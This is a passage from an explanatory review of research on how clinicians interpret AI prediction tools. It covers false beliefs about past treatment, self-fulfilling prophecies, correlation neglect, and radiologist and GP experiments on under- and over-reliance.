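The predictions are identical because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. They are also perfectly calibrated in both worlds, so among past patients for whom the tool predicts an outcome of 2, the average outcome was 2. Records of x and the outcome look the same in both worlds, so neither more training data nor a more accurate model of the same kind would help to tell the worlds apart, even though the extra unit is the right choice in only one of them.

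Suppose the treatment helps, and a clinician sees a patient with an x of 1. The clinician's best guess for the effect, 1, is correct but uncertain. The rule is to give the extra unit if its expected benefit is more than 0.5. Without the tool, the clinician therefore gives it, and the expected outcome is 2.

The tool shows the clinician a prediction of 2, but the clinician is certain, wrongly, that the average past treatment was −1. Under that belief, the prediction equals 1 + effect × (−1), which is 2 only if the effect is −1. The clinician concludes that the treatment is harmful and withholds the extra unit, so the expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. The patient is worse off than without the tool, even though the tool was accurate and the clinician reasoned correctly from the mistaken belief.

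If someone tells the clinician that the average past treatment was 1, the same prediction leads to the opposite conclusion. The clinician now interprets it as 1 + effect × 1, infers that the effect is 1, and gives the extra unit. This one fact corrects the decision because the original error came only from a mistaken belief about past treatment.

The correction works because the clinician already knows that a patient with an x of 1 would have an outcome of 1 on the standard dose, so the rest of the prediction must come from treatment. Clinicians rarely know this about real patients. An oncologist who learns that all the past patients had the heaviest treatment knows what a two-month forecast assumes, but still doesn't know how long the patient would live without that treatment. Clinicians need information about past treatment to interpret the output of a treatment-naive model, but they can't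 work out the treatment's effect from it unless they also have a good idea of what happens to untreated patients.

A clinician who was less certain about past treatment could also have taken the surprising prediction as a sign that this belief was wrong, instead of concluding that the treatment was weaker than expected. Nyberg and colleagues find this pattern in their simulations. After a surprising prediction, the simulated clinician considers several explanations at once. The treatment may be weaker than expected, past doses may have been higher than the clinician believed, or both may be partly true.

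### Which false beliefs made the tool harmful

In the simulations, Nyberg and colleagues made one of the clinician's best guesses wrong at a time and kept the others right. For each setting they did 50 runs, each with a new set of past patients, a newly trained tool and a new patient. The results depended on which belief was false:

| False belief about | What happened when the clinician used the tool |
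|---|---|
| The effect of the treatment | The tool largely corrected the belief, and outcomes improved where the belief would have led to the wrong dose |
| The doses that past patients received | The clinician misjudged the effect of the treatment, and some patients did worse than without the tool |
| Past patients' outcomes, apart from the effects of weight and dose | The clinician misjudged the effect, but only a very extreme false belief changed the dose |
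| The typical weight of past patients | No harm with the standard tool, but harm from even a moderately false belief when the tool was badly specified |

Simple arithmetic with the equations above explains these results. (It ignores the clinician's uncertainty, which makes little difference here.) Without the tool, a clinician who thinks each unit of the drug adds only 0.3 months expects three months from the higher dose and gives the lower one. With the tool, the clinician sees a prediction of 16 months for a patient of average weight. The clinician knows that such a patient would live for about 4 months with no treatment and that similar patients received 12 units, so the drug seems to have added about 12 months, or one month per unit. This new evidence about the treatment leads the clinician to expect ten months from the higher dose and prescribe it.

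The same reasoning goes wrong if the clinician has the past doses wrong. The clinician still has to explain the 12 added months, but divides them by the wrong number of units:

estimated effect = true effect × (actual average past dose / believed average past dose)

A clinician who believes that similar patients received 18 units, when they received 12, will expect 6.7 months from the higher dose instead of 10, which is still enough to prescribe it. The estimate falls below five months only if the clinician believes that past doses were more than twice the actual doses. A clinician who underestimates past doses will overrate the drug, but in this simulation the higher dose is still the right choice.

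Nyberg and colleagues describe the harmful scenarios as realistic, but whether they are depends a lot on how much benefit the clinician requires before giving the higher dose. An error of a factor of two is large, though perhaps not for someone who has never seen any information about past doses. If the clinician required a gain of at least eight months, perhaps because of the higher dose's side effects, overestimating past doses by just over 25% would be enough to reverse the decision. False beliefs about past treatment are therefore most dangerous when the benefit of treating barely justifies it, which is also when clinicians are most likely to want help.

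The arithmetic also shows why false beliefs about outcomes mattered so little. Such a belief would reverse the decision only if a clinician thought that patients live about six months longer than they do, for reasons unrelated to weight or dose. The average untreated patient in this simulation lives four months, so few clinicians would make an error that large.

In the last row of the table, the tool has a design fault. Nyberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a regression that had no intercept, so its line had to predict zero survival at zero weight. The slope of this line depends heavily on how much the past patients weighed, so a clinician who is wrong about their typical weight misjudges what the prediction implies about the treatment and can choose the wrong dose. Beliefs about the past patients' weight made no difference with an ordinary regression. The faulty tool could still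 correct a false belief about the treatment's effect, because the clinician could use the prediction to learn about the training data without accepting it as a forecast.

In further simulations, the tool used between 2 and 32 patient characteristics instead of one, and the results hardly changed. A more detailed model of the same kind would therefore not protect patients from a clinician's false beliefs about how past patients were treated.

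### Why accuracy figures can hide the harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a tool's accuracy after introducing it can miss the harm it does. In the paper's main example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who benefited from it.

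To illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and that radiotherapy makes no difference to their survival.

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 50% |

One patient in ten now dies within six months but would previously have lived longer. Yet the model is now better at distinguishing patients who will survive from those who won't. The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of this ability, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Here it rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with a poor prognosis now have an even worse one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In their own simulations,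 some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose doctors previously gave nobody a preventive drug and now give it to patients whom a model rates as high-risk. If the drug works, those patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from everyone else, so the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw a tool that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a change in AUC indicates harm or benefit depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Evaluators therefore need to know the historical treatment policy as much as clinicians do. These results strictly apply only when the model sorts patients into two groups and doctors had previously treated all of them alike.

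Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would be alive after six months, but only 30% were. However, successful treatment also makes predictions wrong, so poor calibration after a tool's introduction isn't always a bad sign. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) calls this the "prediction paradox", in which predictions become invalid because they change what people do.

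Good calibration after deployment can also be a sign that a tool hasn't helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past patients and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then its use either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom it made no difference. A treatment-naive tool that improves patients' outcomes must therefore lose some of its calibration. This goes further than Nyberg and colleagues' example, in which calibration couldn't show which treatment was better.

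Self-fulfilling predictions also make false beliefs harder to correct. A doctor who wrongly thinks that radiotherapy is futile for fast-growing tumours stops giving it and then watches those patients die as predicted, which seems to support the belief. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to small cell lung cancer as a possible real example. Doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile. The paper doesn't show that this has harmed anyone, but accurate predictions wouldn't rule out harm.

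The most reliable check is to measure what happens to patients. Both van Geloven and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which give the tool to randomly chosen hospitals or clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

### How far this applies to real clinicians

No clinicians took part in Nyberg and colleagues' experiments, and the patients were simulated. All the relationships were linear, the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and the hypothetical clinician saw only one prediction. The simulations can't show whether clinicians who used a tool for months would gradually discover that their beliefs about past treatment were wrong or become more confident in them.

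The simulated clinician also reasons perfectly. Nyberg and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but give three reasons for assuming it. First, other researchers have called for formal models of how people make decisions with AI, even if these start from a rational user. Second, software agents may come to learn from the predictions of other models, and the results would apply to them as well. The third reason, and the most persuasive, is that the assumption isolates the cause of the harm. Because the clinician makes no updating errors, the harm to patients must come from the false belief and not from poor reasoning.

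The simulations show that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. A clinician would be misled in this way only if they were willing to change their mind about a treatment because of one prediction. The simulated clinician is very willing because, although their best guess about the drug's effect is right in most of the settings, they are so unsure of it that they see about a one-in-six chance that the drug shortens life. Large trials have measured the effects of many real treatments, and a doctor who knows those trials would be more likely to conclude that past patients had been treated differently than to give up on the drug. The simulations are therefore most relevant to treatments for which the evidence is weak.

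Clinicians who know the trial results can still make the wrong decision. The clinician in the anticoagulant example knew exactly how well the drug worked, but mistook a 3% risk among mostly treated patients for the risk without treatment. A false belief about past treatment can thus do harm by distorting the clinician's estimate of either the treatment's effect or the patient's untreated risk. Nyberg and colleagues study only distorted estimates of the treatment's effect.

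It is also unclear how often clinicians hold such false beliefs, or whether they think about past treatment at all. Nyberg and colleagues assume that their clinician has no information about it because this is still common, although recent guidelines suggest telling users. They propose auditing users' beliefs before a tool comes into use, which would at least show how common false beliefs are. A clinician who has never considered past treatment may take the prediction as what will happen if they do nothing. This amounts to believing that past patients went untreated, which would be false for QRISK3 or the pneumonia model.

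### Predictions under specified treatments

The clinician wouldn't have to guess how past patients were treated if the tool gave two predictions for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. Statisticians call these "predictions under interventions". Van Geloven and colleagues argue that any model meant to guide treatment should provide them.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built several models of this kind from the records of 4 million people in the UK. They illustrate the models with an invented patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she doesn't, the same reversal as in PREDICT. When Sperrin and colleagues fixed the effect of the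 drugs at a value from published trials and estimated everything else from the records, Jane's risk was 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without them.

Both models were very well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.1 percentage points between predicted and observed risks, but a clinician who compared the two figures from each would reach opposite conclusions about the drugs. (The researchers had to check the two models against different outcomes, because the models predict different things.)

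Predictions under interventions can still be wrong when a patient returns. Suppose Jane takes the drugs and comes back three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The same model now estimates her risk with the drugs at 11.05%. This counts part of the drugs' benefit twice, once for the drugs themselves and again for the lower blood pressure they caused. Sperrin and colleagues corrected this by always entering her blood pressure from before treatment. Her estimated risk is then 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without them at both visits.

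Another of their models estimates Jane's risk under several options. Her risk is 16.88% if she changes nothing, 12.64% if she takes statins, and 10.74% if drugs lower her blood pressure to 120. It would be 6.22% if she lowered her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol to healthy levels. These estimates are much closer to what Jane and her doctor need to know than a single estimate of her risk under current care.

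If their predictions are right, tools like this would remove most of the problem that Nyberg and colleagues describe. The clinician would no longer have to infer the treatment's effect from a forecast about people whose treatment is unknown. Any remaining disagreement would also be easier to see. In the first corrected model, the drugs cut Jane's risk by about a quarter. A doctor who thinks they would work only half as well for her can calculate that her risk with them would be about 15%, and can explain why.

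But the predictions depend on the effects that the developers put in, and these are hard to check. The trials may have involved different kinds of patients, and Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the published effects they used may be somewhat biased for this purpose. Most of their tests assumed that these effects were correct. When they used a method without that assumption, the model with several options appeared to be poorly calibrated, but the method was unreliable here because few patients had stayed on the same treatment for long enough. When they tried to estimate the treatments' effects from the records, the effects came out reversed, probably because the records didn't capture all the reasons why doctors had treated some patients and not others.

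Developers could avoid much of this by using data from randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are usually too small for this and exclude too many kinds of patients. If developers use ordinary records instead, they need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

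Clinicians would also need to know which kind of tool they have. PREDICT and Sperrin and colleagues' models both let the user switch blood-pressure medication on or off and see a new risk. In PREDICT the change mostly reflects which patients doctors chose to treat, while in Sperrin and colleagues' models it estimates the drugs' effect. The two look the same on a screen, so a clinician who mistakes one for the other could still stop a drug that the patient needs. Nyberg and colleagues have not yet simulated tools that predict outcomes under specified treatments, so nobody knows how much harm this mistake would do.

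## Beliefs about the tool's accuracy and about what it already takes into account

A clinician who sees a tool's output has to judge how accurate the tool is and how far the evidence behind the output overlaps with what they have already considered. A mistake about the overlap can reverse a decision even when the clinician knows the tool's accuracy exactly. For example, a clinician gives the patient with a suspected urinary infection a 30% probability of having one, and would treat at 60%. An AI tool exactly as accurate as the dipstick gives a positive result, which multiplies the odds by 1.93 and raises the probability to about 45%. The clinician then sees that the dipstick is also positive, but the AI tool had already used the dipstick as an input. If the tool made full use of it, the probability should stay at 45% and the clinician should withhold the antibiotic. A clinician who treats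 the dipstick as new evidence multiplies the odds by 1.93 again, arrives at about 61% and prescribes. Their arithmetic and their accuracy figures for both tests are correct, but they have counted the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

Overlap can matter much more than this. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI tool each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the tool reads the same X-ray as the doctor and makes the same mistakes, its agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the evidence is separate would then overestimate the risk, while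 one who wrongly dismisses an independent warning as repetition would estimate 6.5% when the chance is 83%.

### Weighting an output and allowing for overlap

Agarwal and colleagues measure both judgments with a weighted form of Bayes' rule, which they take from the economist David Grether:

log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(prior odds)

This is the formula that Rastogi and colleagues use for anchoring and confirmation bias, written in logarithms. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. If b is smaller than d, the clinician under-weights the AI's output relative to their own judgment, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". If b is larger than d, the clinician over-weights it, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation bias", although many researchers use that term only for following wrong advice.

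The weights don't capture overlap between the clinician's evidence and the AI's, because overlap affects the likelihood ratio itself. The correct ratio compares how often the AI gives this output for patients with the condition and for patients without it, counting only patients who look to the clinician like this one. A clinician who ignores the overlap uses the ratio for all patients. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect", a broader version of correlation neglect that covers any statistical link between the two sources of evidence.

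The two ratios can shift the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 50% and the AI puts it at 30%. If only 20% of all patients have the abnormality, an output of 30% looks like mild evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. But when this radiologist is suspicious and the abnormality is present, the AI usually gives a much higher figure. Suppose that, among X-rays the radiologist puts at 50%, an output of 30% is twice as common when the abnormality is absent. The correct ratio is then 0.5, and the radiologist should lower the estimate to 33%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would raise it to 63%.

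Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who give the AI's output too little weight, but otherwise update correctly, never make worse decisions for having seen it. Their beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change should have been changed. Either over-weighting the output or ignoring its overlap with information the user already has can make decisions worse. So if an informative output makes users' decisions worse, under-weighting can't be the whole explanation.

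### Radiologists with an accurate classifier

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals, and gave them the records of past patients from Stanford's health system. In a two-by-two design, the radiologists saw the chest X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. They then gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

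The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and uses only the image. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and combining its predictions perfectly with a radiologist's own estimates would have raised this to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. But the radiologists' accuracy didn't improve significantly on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%.

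Average accuracy was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability became more accurate when it was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that an abnormality was absent.

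In the version of the formula that best fits these results, the radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, giving it a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight of 0.88. With those weights, a radiologist who starts at 30% and sees an output with a likelihood ratio of 10 goes up to only 46%, when the right answer would be 81% if the evidence were independent. The AI's weight rises to 0.53 in a version where radiologists fully account for the overlap between the two, but that version fits much worse and can't reproduce the harm from middling probabilities.

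Agarwal and colleagues then tested the explanation on individual assessments. For each, they compared the apparent evidence in the AI's output (its likelihood ratio among all patients) with the new evidence (its likelihood ratio given the radiologist's own reading). Error here is the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer.

| Apparent evidence compared with new evidence | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
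|---|---|---|
| Same direction, and no stronger | 25.1% | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The average effect was close to zero because the gains and losses, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out. In more than a fifth of assessments, a radiologist who accepted the output without question would have shifted their assessment away from the correct answer.

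Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, and most of the benefit came from those cases. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that radiologists use the AI only to raise their estimates because they fear being sued for a missed finding.

The two errors partly offset each other. The radiologist in the earlier example, who should have gone from 50% down to 33%, goes up to 63% by taking the AI's output at face value but only to 53% by giving it a weight of 0.26. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) divides a user's loss of accuracy into a cost of ignoring overlap and a cost of trusting the AI too little. For a user who ignores overlap, a stronger AI can lower accuracy once:

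overlap > 1 − trust / 2

A radiologist who takes the AI's evidence at face value (a trust of 1) risks becoming less accurate once half of the evidence is shared, while one who gives it half that weight runs this risk only once three-quarters is shared. Persuading radiologists to trust an accurate tool more could therefore make them less accurate, unless they also learn to allow for what they already know.

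### When an informative tool makes decisions worse

Amin and colleagues give the general condition for this kind of harm. For common measures of error, such as squared error, they prove that:

gain from the tool = value of its new information − loss from misusing it

The value of the new information is how much a perfect user's decisions would improve if they added the tool to what they already know. The loss from misuse is how far the actual user falls short of that improvement. A tool makes decisions worse when the loss is larger than the value, which can happen even if the tool is accurate and provides new information.

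To show when it happens, they model a clinician who knows exactly how accurate both sources are but treats them as independent. Overlap is the share of the tool's information that the clinician already has. The table applies their formulas to a case where the tool has half as much information as the clinician, and the clinician's own observations are as informative as their prior knowledge of such patients. The figures are percentages of the clinician's error without the tool.

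| Overlap | Value of new information | Loss from misuse | Net effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 13.6% lower |
| 50% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% lower |
| 80% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% higher |

More overlap hurts twice, because the tool has less to add and the clinician has more to count twice. In this model, a tool always helps if the overlap is below one half, however weak the tool is. Above one half, it helps only if:

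tool's information > (prior information + clinician's information) × (2 × overlap − 1)

Information here means statistical precision, or 1 divided by the variance. With an overlap of 80%, the tool in the table would need 1.2 times as much information as the clinician before it helped. But a tool with that much information is more accurate without the clinician. When overlap is this high, the best choice is always the clinician alone or the tool alone.

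How much a tool's information overlaps with the clinician's depends mostly on the task. A radiologist and an image classifier use the same image, while a tool for urinary infections could draw on years of records that a GP has no time to read. Improving a tool won't necessarily reduce the overlap, because if it keeps drawing on the same sources, it gains new and redundant information in roughly the same proportions. Amin and colleagues suggest that developers could train tools specifically to predict what clinicians miss.

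They also conclude that replacing the clinician is eventually unavoidable, because they assume that the AI keeps improving while clinicians go on counting shared evidence twice. If clinicians combined the evidence correctly, a clinician with the tool would always be at least as accurate as the tool alone. The model also assumes that all the evidence follows a normal distribution and that clinicians ignore the overlap completely, so its thresholds are only illustrative and a hospital could not apply them.

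### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the radiologists' results that a hospital could use the AI's output to decide who handles each case, instead of showing it to everyone. They calculated the best choice among a radiologist alone, the AI alone and a radiologist with the AI, using the accuracy they had observed for each. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per case and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

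For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can indicate pneumonia, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more of the uncertain cases should go to radiologists. Even at very high costs, though, radiologists should handle only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every case, the most accurate division would reduce errors and save $4.90 per case.

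The reason for keeping radiologists and AI apart is that the radiologists used the AI badly. If they had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should have gone to a radiologist with the AI. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist who saw its output would make the same decision.

The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, but a hospital saves no reading time by letting the AI rule out one condition if a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for others. Radiologists might also behave differently if they know they receive only the cases that are hard for the AI. The split between radiologists and the AI reflects a classifier from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably handle a larger share of cases.

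Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has since argued for separate roles more generally. In July 2025, he and the physician Eric Topol published an editorial calling for a clear division of work between AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar was waiting for systems that could handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident, but said "we're not there yet" in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

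A less drastic option is to hide only the AI's uncertain outputs, since those did the most harm. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), a study with clinicians, reports that they then miss more patients who have the condition.

### The same evidence labelled as AI or as a dipstick

The radiologists' experiment can't show whether they discounted the output because it came from AI, since it included no other source of the same accuracy for comparison. Huang and colleagues included one in a late 2025 survey of 372 physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of young women with symptoms of a urinary infection and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result.

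The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive results from either a familiar dipstick or a hypothetical AI tool that predicted infection from the patient's records and dipstick. They told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 for a positive result and one-third for a negative one. They gave the AI a yes-or-no output partly to avoid the intermediate probabilities that had caused trouble for radiologists.

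Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. They under-relied on the AI, meaning they gave its output less weight than its stated accuracy warranted.

Most of the shortfall came from physicians who hardly used the AI. About 34% of those who saw its output changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result. The physicians who hardly used the AI were no older than their colleagues, no less familiar with generative AI, and no different in the quality of their antibiotic prescribing, but their clinics tended to hold more consultations by phone and fewer by email or video. When Huang and colleagues asked what influenced them, they were more likely to express general distrust ("I don't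 trust AI yet" was one answer) or complain that they couldn't see how the tool worked. Physicians who used the AI were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish physicians are rarely held personally responsible for injuries to patients.

The physicians also missed the fact that a negative result was stronger evidence than a positive one. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight they gave to each kind of result, using the same weighted formula as Agarwal and colleagues. For a physician who starts at 50%, the estimated weights imply these probabilities:

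| Result | Bayes' rule | Labelled as a dipstick | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians revised their estimates after a dipstick result almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. With the AI, they raised their estimates by 15 points after a positive result and lowered them by 15 points after a negative one, as if the two were equally informative. Physicians who did use the AI still responded to its positive results at least as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave its negative results only about three-quarters of the weight they should have.

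This affected treatment. When physicians had intended to prescribe an antibiotic before seeing a result, a negative dipstick changed their minds in 40% of cases and a negative AI result in about 25%. Across all cases with a negative result, physicians prescribed in 14% after a dipstick and about 18% after the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Positive results led to similar prescribing under both labels. The patients were fictional, so the experiment can't show which prescriptions were mistakes. But if physicians don't fully believe a tool when it rules out infection, antibiotic use will tend to increase.

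### Telling physicians about the overlap

In the second part of the Danish experiment, physicians saw three more patients, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told half the physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick result. They told the other half that it had, and repeated this under the dipstick result on every screen. Two independent results are stronger evidence than two that overlap, so physicians in the second group should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than those in the first.

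Physicians responded to the pair of results in much the same way whether or not they had been told that one contained the other. The size of the change differed by 0.2 points between the two conditions, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 3 points.

Huang and colleagues interpret this as correlation neglect. Physicians with overlapping results did give a pair of positive results nearly 1.3 times its proper weight, but those with two independent results gave such a pair only about three-quarters of the weight it deserved. It would be more exact to say that the physicians ignored the information about overlap and made the same moderate adjustment either way.

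The dipstick result also seemed to affect prescribing. For patients with the same mild symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics about 8% of the time after a positive AI result alone, and about twice as often when the screen also showed a positive dipstick that the AI had already used. This comparison involves only 130 decisions and isn't randomised, because every physician saw the AI result alone first. The dipstick may also have added some information, because a yes-or-no output doesn't show whether the AI's underlying score was just above the cut-off or far above it, and a positive dipstick makes a high score more likely. It should still have counted for less than an independent dipstick, but physicians in the randomised comparison didn't give it less weight.

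### Whether the errors come from beliefs or from updating

Agarwal and colleagues don't determine which kind of error the radiologists made. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures for the classifier's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, learned that it used only the X-ray, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. At the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

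False beliefs could still explain the radiologists' behaviour. For example, a radiologist might accept that the AI is accurate but give its output too little weight because they overestimate their own accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyses the same experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. A separate experiment on AI recommendations, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), found signs that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Both results suggest that people give AI too little weight partly because of false beliefs, which better information could reduce.

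The neglect of overlap could also come from a false belief. A radiologist can know that the classifier reads the same X-ray without knowing how often it makes the same mistakes as a radiologist. Someone who believes that a computer detects quite different things in an image would reasonably treat its output as separate evidence. Nobody had told the radiologists otherwise, and they saw too few cases to find out for themselves.

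In the Danish comparison, physicians who saw the dipstick came close to Bayes' rule, so the poor response to AI can't be due to a general inability to interpret a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Before the researchers gave them these figures, the physicians had slightly underestimated the dipstick's accuracy, with average guesses of about 76% for sensitivity and 50% for specificity.

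Discounting the AI a little may have been reasonable, because it drew on the patient's records and the physicians had already considered her age and whether she had diabetes before they saw its result. A dipstick result overlaps much less with what they had already considered. But the descriptions contained so little of the patient's history that this overlap could justify only a small discount, and it wouldn't explain why the physicians gave positive results nearly full weight.

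The one-third of physicians who ignored the AI probably didn't believe what the researchers told them about its accuracy. Their disbelief was an error only in the experiment, where the stated accuracy was true by definition. In a real clinic, a physician who has only a developer's word for a tool's accuracy might be right to wait for better evidence. Their under-reliance should then shrink as the evidence improves.

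Disbelief is a less natural explanation for how physicians treated negative results. Someone who doubted the AI's accuracy in general would discount positive results too, and the physicians who used the AI did not. The physicians also took the stated figures into account, since in the second part of the experiment those whose tests had a higher stated accuracy changed their estimates more. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians have learned a rule for interpreting the dipstick but have none for the AI. Medical schools teach them that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a condition out, and in Denmark they learn this about the dipstick's white-cell strip in particular. Huang and colleagues suggest that without such a rule for a new AI tool, physicians who know its sensitivity and specificity still treat positive and negative results as equally strong evidence in opposite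 directions. If so, physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly because they had memorised a rule, which hid an updating error that appeared when they used the AI. This fits the survey by Morgan and colleagues, in which practitioners made large errors about an unnamed test even though they had all the necessary figures.

The weights alone can't prove this. A physician who believed that the AI's sensitivity and specificity were both about 65%, and applied Bayes' rule perfectly, would produce the same pattern as the average physician in the AI group. Fear of missing an infection could also weaken the response to a reassuring result. Huang and colleagues reply that fear should make physicians respond less to negative results than to positive ones, whereas physicians moved their estimates equally far in both directions. But the negative result was stronger evidence than the positive one, so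 they would also have moved equally far if fear had cancelled about half of its effect. That would be a coincidence, so Huang and colleagues' explanation is more likely, but it doesn't rule out fear.

The evidence for an updating error is strongest for overlap. Each time the physicians made an estimate, they could see that the AI had already included the dipstick result, but this made no difference. Fewer than 30% said they could interpret a dipstick better than the AI, and excluding them didn't change the result. Excluding the physicians who had ignored the AI didn't change it either. The physicians lacked a way to use the fact that the result was already included. They couldn't tell from it how far to lower an estimate, and using it meant disregarding a result that they could see and had always used. More than three-quarters said it was important to them to see the dipstick result separately.

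Both experiments gave clinicians little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists who used an AI tool in their daily work to detect blood clots in the lung. The rate at which they disagreed with the tool fell sharply soon after its introduction, then levelled off. They may have learned how accurate it was, or they may have stopped checking it. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of follow-up scans. Some of those radiologists had presumably been wrong to overrule the AI, but treatment can also dissolve a clot before the next scan, so the figure can't be used to tell how many.

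## Over-reliance, and how it differs from reasonable trust

The radiologists and the Danish physicians mostly gave AI too little weight, but clinicians can also give it too much. Over-reliance means following a tool's output when the evidence available to the user doesn't warrant it. Most researchers use a simpler definition, in which users over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). These cases are easy to count, but the definition depends on whether the advice was correct, which the user couldn't know at the time.

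*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to the usual, simpler definition of over-reliance with an extreme case in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure of the answer and follows this AI has acted sensibly, but the definition counts that choice as over-reliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. The paper proposes judging the user's strategy instead, so that following the AI is appropriate whenever the user could expect it to do better than they would.

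The two definitions also come apart for a tool of ordinary accuracy. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and is right about 90% of them. A clinician finds 800 of these patients difficult and would be right about 70% of them unaided. The other 200 are easier, perhaps because the examination turned up a telling sign, and the clinician would be right about 95% of those. Suppose also that the clinician and the tool make their mistakes independently, and that a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. The clinician's best strategy is to follow the tool on the difficult patients and their own judgment on the easier ones. They will disagree with the tool about 300 patients:

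| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 216 | 9 |
| Tool is wrong | 56 | 19 |

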